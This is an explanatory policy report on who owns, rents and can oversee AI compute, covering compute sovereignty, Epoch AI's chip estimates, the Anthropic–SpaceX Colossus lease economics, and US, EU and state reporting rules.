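# Owning or Renting AI Compute: Who Controls It, Who Can Oversee It and What It Costs the Environment

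## What it means to own, operate or use AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies, governments and researchers use to train and run AI systems. It consists of specialised chips, the servers and networks that link them, and datacentres, the large industrial buildings that supply them with power and cooling. The most capable systems need tens of thousands of these chips at once, which few organisations can afford. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, and reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

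Most users of compute rent it. Does a state or firm need to own the compute it relies on, or is dependable access enough? *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference among the risks of relying on datacentres that foreigners host or own. Almost no one, however, can own the whole supply chain. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, treats full sovereignty as economically and technologically infeasible for most states, but acknowledges that a foreign supplier can restrict or revoke access when politics shift. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies at each layer, spreads them across several suppliers and allies, and uses procurement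 and technical standards to keep its systems portable.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a supplier or its government is to cut a customer off, and how fast the customer could find a replacement. American export controls temporarily forced the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). That case involved models rather than chips, but a foreign customer who rents either faces the same kind of risk.

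### Chips, workloads and units

AI chips are accelerators, which perform many arithmetic operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. Developers use them for training and inference. In training, a model adjusts its internal values over vast amounts of data until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but popular systems answer millions of people, so inference can use more compute in total. Sastry and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud division, which once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload.

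Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations it takes, and some laws impose duties for runs above a set total. Measuring a stock of chips requires a different unit, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip of 2023. To calculate it, Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses peak speeds from chip specifications, but a chip's actual speed depends on the job.

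Two ratios describe how efficiently a datacentre uses electricity and water. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the datacentre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water the datacentre consumes for each kilowatt-hour the equipment uses. If the equipment uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, a PUE of 1.3 means the whole datacentre uses 130,000 kilowatt-hours, and a WUE of 0.5 means it consumes 50,000 litres of water. Because neither ratio measures total use, a very large datacentre can have an excellent PUE and still strain the local grid.

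### The powers inside the word "ownership"

Saying that someone "owns" compute can mean that they hold title to the chips, hold title to the building, run daily operations, have the right to allocate time on the machines, use the machines, or have legal jurisdiction over the site. In a simple case, one company has all of these powers except legal jurisdiction. Often they are divided among several parties.

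In a hypothetical datacentre outside Porto, an investment fund in Dublin owns the accelerators and leases them out. A property company owns the land and the building. An American cloud company runs the site; its staff replace failed parts and its software controls each user's access. A Portuguese research agency has reserved the entire capacity for five years and decides how many hours each project gets. A start-up in Lisbon has won some of those hours and is using them to train a model. Portugal, as the host state, makes the laws that apply at the site, from planning permission to data protection.

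Each of these parties has some control over the datacentre, but they can exercise it at very different speeds. If the lease payments stop, the Dublin fund can reclaim its chips, though probably only after months of legal argument. The property company is in a similar position. The cloud company can lock the start-up out within minutes. The research agency can deny a project more hours, but the start-up knows best what the project computes with the hours it has, and the agency may have little idea. Portugal can inspect the site, fine the companies and refuse an extension, but it would struggle to make the American operator keep the service running against an order from Washington. The US government therefore has some power over a building it doesn't own. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to answer government requests for data, wherever the data are stored.

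Real arrangements are at least this complicated. Epoch AI notes that some datacentres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have joint owners, such as outside investors, and that a technology company may own a cluster outright and still pledge it as collateral for a loan. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A rule that places duties on "the owner" can therefore apply to a lender or landlord who has never seen the tenant's code.

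### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, provides the most widely used way to sort out these powers for states. Its three levels are the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the datacentres, and the nationality of the accelerator vendors. A country can do well on one level and badly on another.

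Researchers took a census of nine public cloud providers, which rent computing to any paying customer. Three are from the United States, three from China and three from Europe, and together they hold about 70% of the world market. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of interconnected datacentres in one area. They found 225 regions, of which 132 offered accelerators, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. Those 132 regions were spread across 33 countries, with 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Of the 33 countries, 24 had hardware suited to training, and the other nine had chips useful mainly for inference. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

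American companies ran 87 of the same regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The European Union hosts slightly more regions than the United States, but European providers in the census run fewer than one in twenty of the world total. If sovereignty means having a domestic provider on domestic soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European states have it, though the census leaves out small local providers that may matter in their own countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reports a similar pattern in a newer dataset of datacentre projects outside the United States, with American companies operating 48% of them by investment value.

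Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic based on the Oxford data, counts only the United States and China as having accelerators from domestic suppliers. State programmes also depend on foreign suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), a Washington think tank's index of such programmes, finds Nvidia's GPUs in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, which may reflect more independence or merely less disclosure.

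A country can host much more AI compute than it controls. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over about 0.1%. The rest depends largely on foreign cloud companies and their control plane, the software they use to manage their machines. The researchers told Parliament that servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

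The level a government should care about depends on its main concern. A state that wants to enforce its own rules on AI developers gains most from having the compute on its territory, where its inspectors and courts can reach it. A state that fears being cut off needs a provider it can trust and, beyond that, a supply of chips. Territory also carries the clearest local burden. Hawkins and colleagues point out that policies to attract datacentres increase energy, water and land use as well as security of supply. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) identifies compute as the part of AI sovereignty with the heaviest physical footprint.

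Counting regions has a serious limit because a region with a few hundred old GPUs counts as much as one with a hundred thousand new ones. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins acknowledged this in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, their report on an earlier census from October 2023. None of the ten experts they interviewed could or would supply numbers of chips, which the cloud companies treat as highly confidential. That census found 101 regions with GPUs in 30 countries, so the map has filled in a little since then, but it still doesn't show how many chips each region has.

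### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI tries to estimate the quantity of AI compute. It uses chip vendors' reported revenue to infer how much computing power they sold, then assigns the chips to buyers based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. A simulation repeats the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, to produce a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

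By this method, Epoch AI finds that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The series stops there because the data for early 2026 were not yet final. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, yet Chinese providers ran 39 of the 132 regions in the census, which suggests how misleading a count of regions can be. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch includes private clusters and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

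Epoch does not apply a strict legal test of ownership, and it counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that supplies it. In the Porto example, it would probably list the American operator as the owner and leave out the fund in Dublin. This may be a better guide than legal title to who can switch the machines off, but it means the figures are not a register of who legally owns them.

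Using AI compute is distinct from owning or operating it. Epoch AI published its first estimates of use in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers all the research, training and inference of five leading developers. The estimates draw on the developers' own statements about electrical power where these exist, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of large datacentres.

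| Developer | Use in December 2025, median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, with some rented |
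| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The developer with the highest median owns very little of the compute it uses, and the one that owns most of its compute comes last. Renting has not kept firms, at least, from the frontier. The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely. DeepMind's interval is wide because the power to allocate compute leaves few public traces. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google has, but not how it divides them between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its advertising business.

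The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's stock, the five developers together used roughly 30% of it. This is a rough estimate from uncertain numbers, but it implies that most AI compute was used for other things or not yet installed.

### Why regulators look to compute

In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the standard argument for why governments that want to oversee AI should start with compute rather than data, algorithms, skilled people or finished models. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy once they leak, whereas a chip is a physical object that is unavailable to others while one user occupies it. The paper describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with a concentrated supply chain. It argues that governments can use compute to see who is developing powerful systems, to steer capacity towards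 some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules by withholding compute from those who break them. Since then, some of these four properties have held up better than others.

Large AI clusters have become harder to overlook. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100s that drew upwards of 25 megawatts. By the company's own account, OpenAI's whole fleet reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes use. But Epoch's public map of large AI datacentres covers only a minority of the estimated world stock, and finding a datacentre reveals little about the work done inside it. To learn that, someone with access to the machines has to monitor and report on their use, which raises privacy problems. In a rented datacentre, the party with access is often not the owner. Sastry and colleagues added that developers might one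 day spread a training run over many small sites, which would make detection much less effective.

Cloud operators have become better able to exclude users from compute. Customers can now restrict their inference to chosen territories. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, rates these controls as ready for use and reports that the major vendors sell them. An operator could use the same controls to block a territory. Exclusion works less well once chips are no longer in the vendor's possession. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Epoch doubts that smuggling could close a gap of millions of chips.

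Chips are still easy to count and their rated speeds easy to add up, but the total is now a weaker guide to what regulators care about. Training compute was always a proxy for a model's capabilities, as Sastry and colleagues said, and newer "reasoning" models improve their answers by using more compute when they are run. Hawkins and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as examples. A count of training FLOP leaves out this additional compute, so a regulator who wanted to include it would need records of inference, which operators and developers hold.

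The supply chain has changed most at the stage of chip design. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for datacentre GPUs. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Google's own TPUs now amount to almost 4 million H100e, close to a fifth of the world's AI computing power by Epoch's figures. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia during the past year as the leading source of AI compute, measured by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. The US government therefore has less leverage over Chinese developers through Nvidia than it had in 2024. Further down the chain, concentration has increased because the five hyperscalers now hold a larger share of the world's chips. All five are American, so the US government has jurisdiction over the companies that hold most of the world's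 AI compute, including what they have installed abroad.

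## Renting from a rival: Anthropic and the Colossus 1 datacentre

Colossus 1 is a datacentre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over the site when it absorbed xAI in February 2026. Three months later, SpaceX leased the whole site to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. When Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, it put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The headline quotes Musk's attack on Claude in February.

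SpaceX had more chips than Grok could use. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst interviewed in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion and was short of compute. SpaceX may also have had a technical reason to rent out the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other datacentres. The site has a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A mixture slows one huge training run, because the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest, but it matters much less for inference, which Anthropic mainly wanted the capacity for.

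SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, gives the fullest public account of the original terms. The lease covers about 325,000 GPUs at two sites. About 105,000 of them must therefore be at Colossus 2, the newer datacentre where SpaceX trains Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

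### How long the lease lasts

Press reports of the lease's length ranged from six months to three years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on payments through May 2029. A week later, Musk denied that SpaceX had made any multi-year commitment, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He called it a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter", which may mean that neither could leave for nine months.

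SpaceX also changed its own wording. In its first filing, of 20 May, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that either party could terminate on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. In the amended version of 1 June, it added that neither party could give notice until after the first three months. The amended version is the best evidence for the original deal because it is later and SpaceX is legally liable for false statements in it. Three months plus 90 days' notice makes a minimum of about six months, which fits Musk's 180 days. Payments would stop in May 2029 if neither party cancelled first.

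The two companies have since enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic's IPO filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, put the spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The monthly payment is to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. IBTimes UK reports that, as of November, neither party can cancel until the agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, and each agreement then requires 90 days' notice. The earliest exits are therefore in about April and June 2027. Even if both agreements ran at the full price from December to the end of June, Anthropic would pay less than $22 billion for those seven months, under a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

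SpaceX, the landlord, asked for the short lease, although such a lease can also suit a tenant whose needs may change. capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, quotes Musk as writing that SpaceX made the request and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". SpaceX also told investors that the lease's structure lets it reallocate capacity to its own projects.

### Musk's claim to a right of recall

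Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". Roytburg notes that the companies' press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX's summary of the agreements for investors covers price, capacity, notice and intellectual property, but doesn't mention harm. The summary may have left the clause out, but investors would want to know if SpaceX could cut off its largest compute customer without notice.

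SpaceX may not need a harm clause, because once the initial periods are over it can give notice for any reason, including a belief that Claude is dangerous or a wish to see Grok do better. The clause would matter only during the initial periods or if SpaceX wanted the machines back in less than 90 days. The dispute would then be about who decides what counts as harm to humanity. Musk named no arbitrator, standard of evidence or right of reply. As he phrased it, SpaceX would decide first, and Anthropic would have to go to court afterwards, with its customers already affected.

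A public regulator with a similar power would ordinarily act under a law that defined the harm, give its reasons and defend them on appeal. It would also have to apply the same rule to Grok. SpaceX would be judging a competitor, so it has an interest in the answer. Reclaiming the chips also wouldn't disable a dangerous model, because Anthropic could still run it on machines it rents from Amazon or Google. A regulator with authority over Anthropic could order it to stop running the model anywhere. A landlord's one real advantage is speed, since it already controls the machines.

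SpaceX's financial interests constrain it more than the law does. Its third-quarter accounts show that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Anthropic. In May, the investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

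### What an hour of compute costs

Anthropic's payment of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs works out to $3,846 per GPU per month, or about $5.27 an hour. Dividing by only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 gives $7.78 an hour, which overstates the price because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

The average covers chips of very different speeds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at roughly 300,000 H100e. If the other 105,000 GPUs in the lease are all GB200s, each with about 2.5 times an H100's rated speed, the lease covers some 560,000 H100e at about $3 per H100e-hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from around 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. If that growth was steady, it paid about $2 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium, and this rough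 comparison suggests one of about 50%. But rental prices across the industry have risen by around 30% this year, which would account for much of the difference.

To compare renting with owning, one needs the hourly cost of an owned chip:

hourly cost = (yearly capital cost + yearly operating cost) / (8,760 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip does useful work. An idle chip still costs its owner money, so low utilisation makes each useful hour more expensive. At the break-even utilisation, the owner's cost per useful hour equals the rental price, and above it owning is cheaper than renting.

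In May, Chkaiban expected the lease to bring SpaceX $3–4 billion a year in revenue and more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. His revenue figure was far too low, but the difference implies that he expected power and staff to cost at most $1.5 billion a year, or about $6,800 per GPU. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new deployments were "generating a payback of less than a year" at current prices. A GPU rented at $5.27 for every hour of the year brings in about $46,200, or $39,400 after operating costs, so a payback within a year implies that each GPU costs less than $39,400 to buy and install. This assumes that new chips rent at the same price and that Johnsen, who was speaking to investors as a seller, counted the whole cost of a deployment.

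Suppose, then, that a GPU costs $39,400 and lasts four years. Its yearly capital cost is $9,850, and its total yearly cost is $16,650. That comes to $1.90 an hour at full utilisation and $3.80 at 50%. Owning breaks even with a rent of $5.27 at a utilisation of 36%, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| Four-year life, rent of $5.27, no interest | 36% |
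| The same, with 10% interest on the average balance | 40% |
| The same as the first row, with a two-year life | 57% |
| The same as the first row, with half the rent | 72% |

The calculation is most useful for a customer who pays only for the hours it uses, such as a university group that trains a model twice a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX a fixed sum each month, whether or not it uses the chips. At 60% utilisation, its $5.27 an hour becomes $8.78 per useful hour. Idle time therefore raises Anthropic's hourly cost just as it would an owner's, and the choice between renting and buying depends more on how long the chips will be needed than on how busy they are. On these figures, anyone who needed them for much more than a year would have saved money by buying.

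Anthropic had reason to rent anyway. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt datacentre online. It opened the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, but used the shell of an existing factory. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a cheaper datacentre in 2028 would not have helped the customers it already had. The tenant also avoids being left with old chips if a better generation arrives or demand falls, a risk shown in the two-year row of the table.

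### What the cloud companies received

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier using rented compute long before the SpaceX deal. Neither could have paid for the datacentres it needed out of its early revenue, while the large cloud companies had chips, buildings, power contracts and cash. OpenAI's rented capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic's largest known site at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where it had access to Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

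In return, the cloud companies asked for some mix of shares, promises to spend and exclusivity. OpenAI agreed to all three. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept the right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave up that right too. By then it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI had promised to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services.

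Anthropic spread its dependence more widely. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these shares as mainly strategic business partners. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also quotes the Wall Street Journal's breakdown of Anthropic's spending commitments: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage", and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. By 10 November its total commitments had reached about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

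Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined three such deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025): Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They used the agency's power to demand internal documents. The cloud companies had obtained significant equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. They had also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, so much of the money returned to the investor as sales.

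The staff saw three risks for competition. The partnerships could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other companies to obtain. They could make moving to another cloud harder, both contractually and technically. And they could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about developers whose models compete with their own. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

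Microsoft replied that its partnership had enabled one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and prompted a wave of investment in the industry. This argument has considerable merit. Without the cloud companies' money and chips, Google and Meta might face two fewer competing frontier developers, which is the kind of outcome the FTC is supposed to prevent.

Events since then have weakened the concern about switching. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and has at least six suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Technical lock-in has evidently not trapped the two largest tenants, though it may still trap smaller ones that cannot afford engineers to adapt their software to several kinds of chip. But financial commitments have grown stronger. A developer that owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the machines can add suppliers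 but has little reason to leave.

Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated datacentres that other companies run for it. It still doesn't own the hardware, but the chip supplier and the datacentre operator can now be different companies, so a dispute with one doesn't automatically mean losing both. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in its prospectus.

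### Whether a tenant can train a frontier model

SpaceX told investors that control of "the physical stack" (chip factories, datacentres and power) will determine the future of AI, and it listed full ownership of its training infrastructure among Grok's advantages. But OpenAI and Anthropic trained their frontier systems mostly on rented machines, so a company does not have to own its infrastructure to train one. SpaceX, which believes it owns the largest AI training clusters on Earth, had enough spare capacity to lease one of them to a competitor.

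The Colossus lease is weak evidence against the claim, because Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for inference. If a landlord withdraws machines that answer customers' requests, the tenant can shift some of the work elsewhere and slow the service down. Losing a cluster in the middle of a training run is more serious. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they don't have to start again, but they must find another cluster that is large enough and adapt their software to it. Project Rainier is a better test, because it is a very large site and its owner is an investor with a ten-year spending agreement, which gives it a strong interest in its tenant's success.

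A more defensible claim is that frontier training requires secure access to a very large cluster, and that ownership is one way to get it. Even a laboratory whose parent company owns the machines may have to compete for them. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business and divides the rest between Google DeepMind and uses such as recommendation systems.

Few developers have reached the frontier by renting compute, though, and the two examples here both had unusual backing. Smaller developers do rent at scale. Reflection AI is paying SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). That is about an eighth of what Anthropic first agreed to pay, and it remains to be seen whether it is enough to reach the frontier.

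### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20–30% of the compute in operation. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, and their laboratories used perhaps half of that, or roughly 15% of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for recommendation, images, biology and robotics.

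The share depends partly on how long chips take to install. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were in operation; if it takes two, about 12 million were. Epoch's later estimates total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total, and that their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. Their share after *t* years is then 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the other leading developers grew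 as fast, their combined share would reach 100% sooner.

After that, the developers' compute could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. Continued fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would no longer grow at the fast pace that has driven frontier AI. Progress could continue, because chips would still improve and even a flat budget would add to the stock of chips for years.

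Other users would notice the shortage of compute earlier. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of this year's tight supply and of the 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour. Renters at market prices have been paying that increase, but owners and tenants with long fixed-price contracts have not.

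## Reporting laws: what regulators can learn from owners, cloud providers and developers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) offers only estimates of the leading developers' compute, but a government can require exact figures. What a regulator learns depends on whether the law applies to developers, owners or cloud providers. A developer knows what it is training and how the model performs in tests. The owner of a cluster knows how many chips it has and where they are, and a cloud provider knows who is renting chips and for how long.

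| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, model reports | Developers | Training run above 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| The same order, cluster reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | Peak speed above 10^20 operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US customer-identification rule | Cloud providers, about foreign customers | A foreign customer's account or large training run | Proposed in January 2024, not final |
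| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The lapsed duty to report clusters

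President Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about large training runs, the security of the finished models and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out how this would work in a proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, so the government would often hear about a training run before it began. BIS would then send the companies questions, which they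 would have 30 days to answer. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds.

American companies and their foreign branches had to report a large enough cluster if they acquired, developed or possessed it, whether or not they owned it. In the Porto example, the American cloud company would probably have had to report such a cluster even though the fund in Dublin owned the chips. If the company had worked through a separate Portuguese subsidiary, it might not have had to report anything. The definition of a cluster left another gap, because it counted only machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. Two halls joined by a slower line would have counted as two clusters, and each might have been below the reporting threshold.

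BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European, Californian and New York laws all place duties on developers, so they did not replace the duty on cluster owners.

### What the developer laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Their technical documentation must include the training compute, training time and energy used. These duties apply to developers that offer such models in Europe, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are.

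California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires developers to report how many chips they used or who owned them, so developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold.

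### The proposal for cloud providers

The customer-identification rule would have given the US government a second source of information. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the main duties for American cloud providers: verifying the identity of foreign customers, making sure that foreign resellers had similar identification programmes, and reporting certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have to identify their customers in this way.

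Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 order, but the duty to report AI training came from the revoked order, so Commerce would probably need a new legal basis for it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a separate export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask about the customers of foreign datacentres. That rule is meant to keep large amounts of compute from Chinese companies and others in restricted countries, and it doesn't create a general register of who trains which models.

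### How large a run of 10^26 operations is

The size of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of peak speed it reaches and the time in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about an H100's peak at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

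and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The peak speed of this cluster is 10^20 FLOP per second, exactly the level above which the 2023 order required a report. A smaller cluster can do the same work more slowly, so a developer could carry out a reportable run on an unreported cluster.

Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 was the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s. Under the same assumptions, that fleet is far larger than the thresholds require:

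| Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,743,000 (OpenAI's whole fleet) | 4 hours | 40 hours |

OpenAI could not devote its whole fleet to one run, because the chips are spread over many sites and also serve customers. But a twentieth of the fleet, about 87,000 chips, would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. When BIS proposed that threshold in 2024, it was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. The largest developers can now reach it in about a month with a small part of their chips.

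Smaller developers can reach it too. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $210 million at $3 an hour, about the rate in Anthropic's original lease from SpaceX. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month, so it could cover that cost in about six weeks if it used the machines for nothing else.

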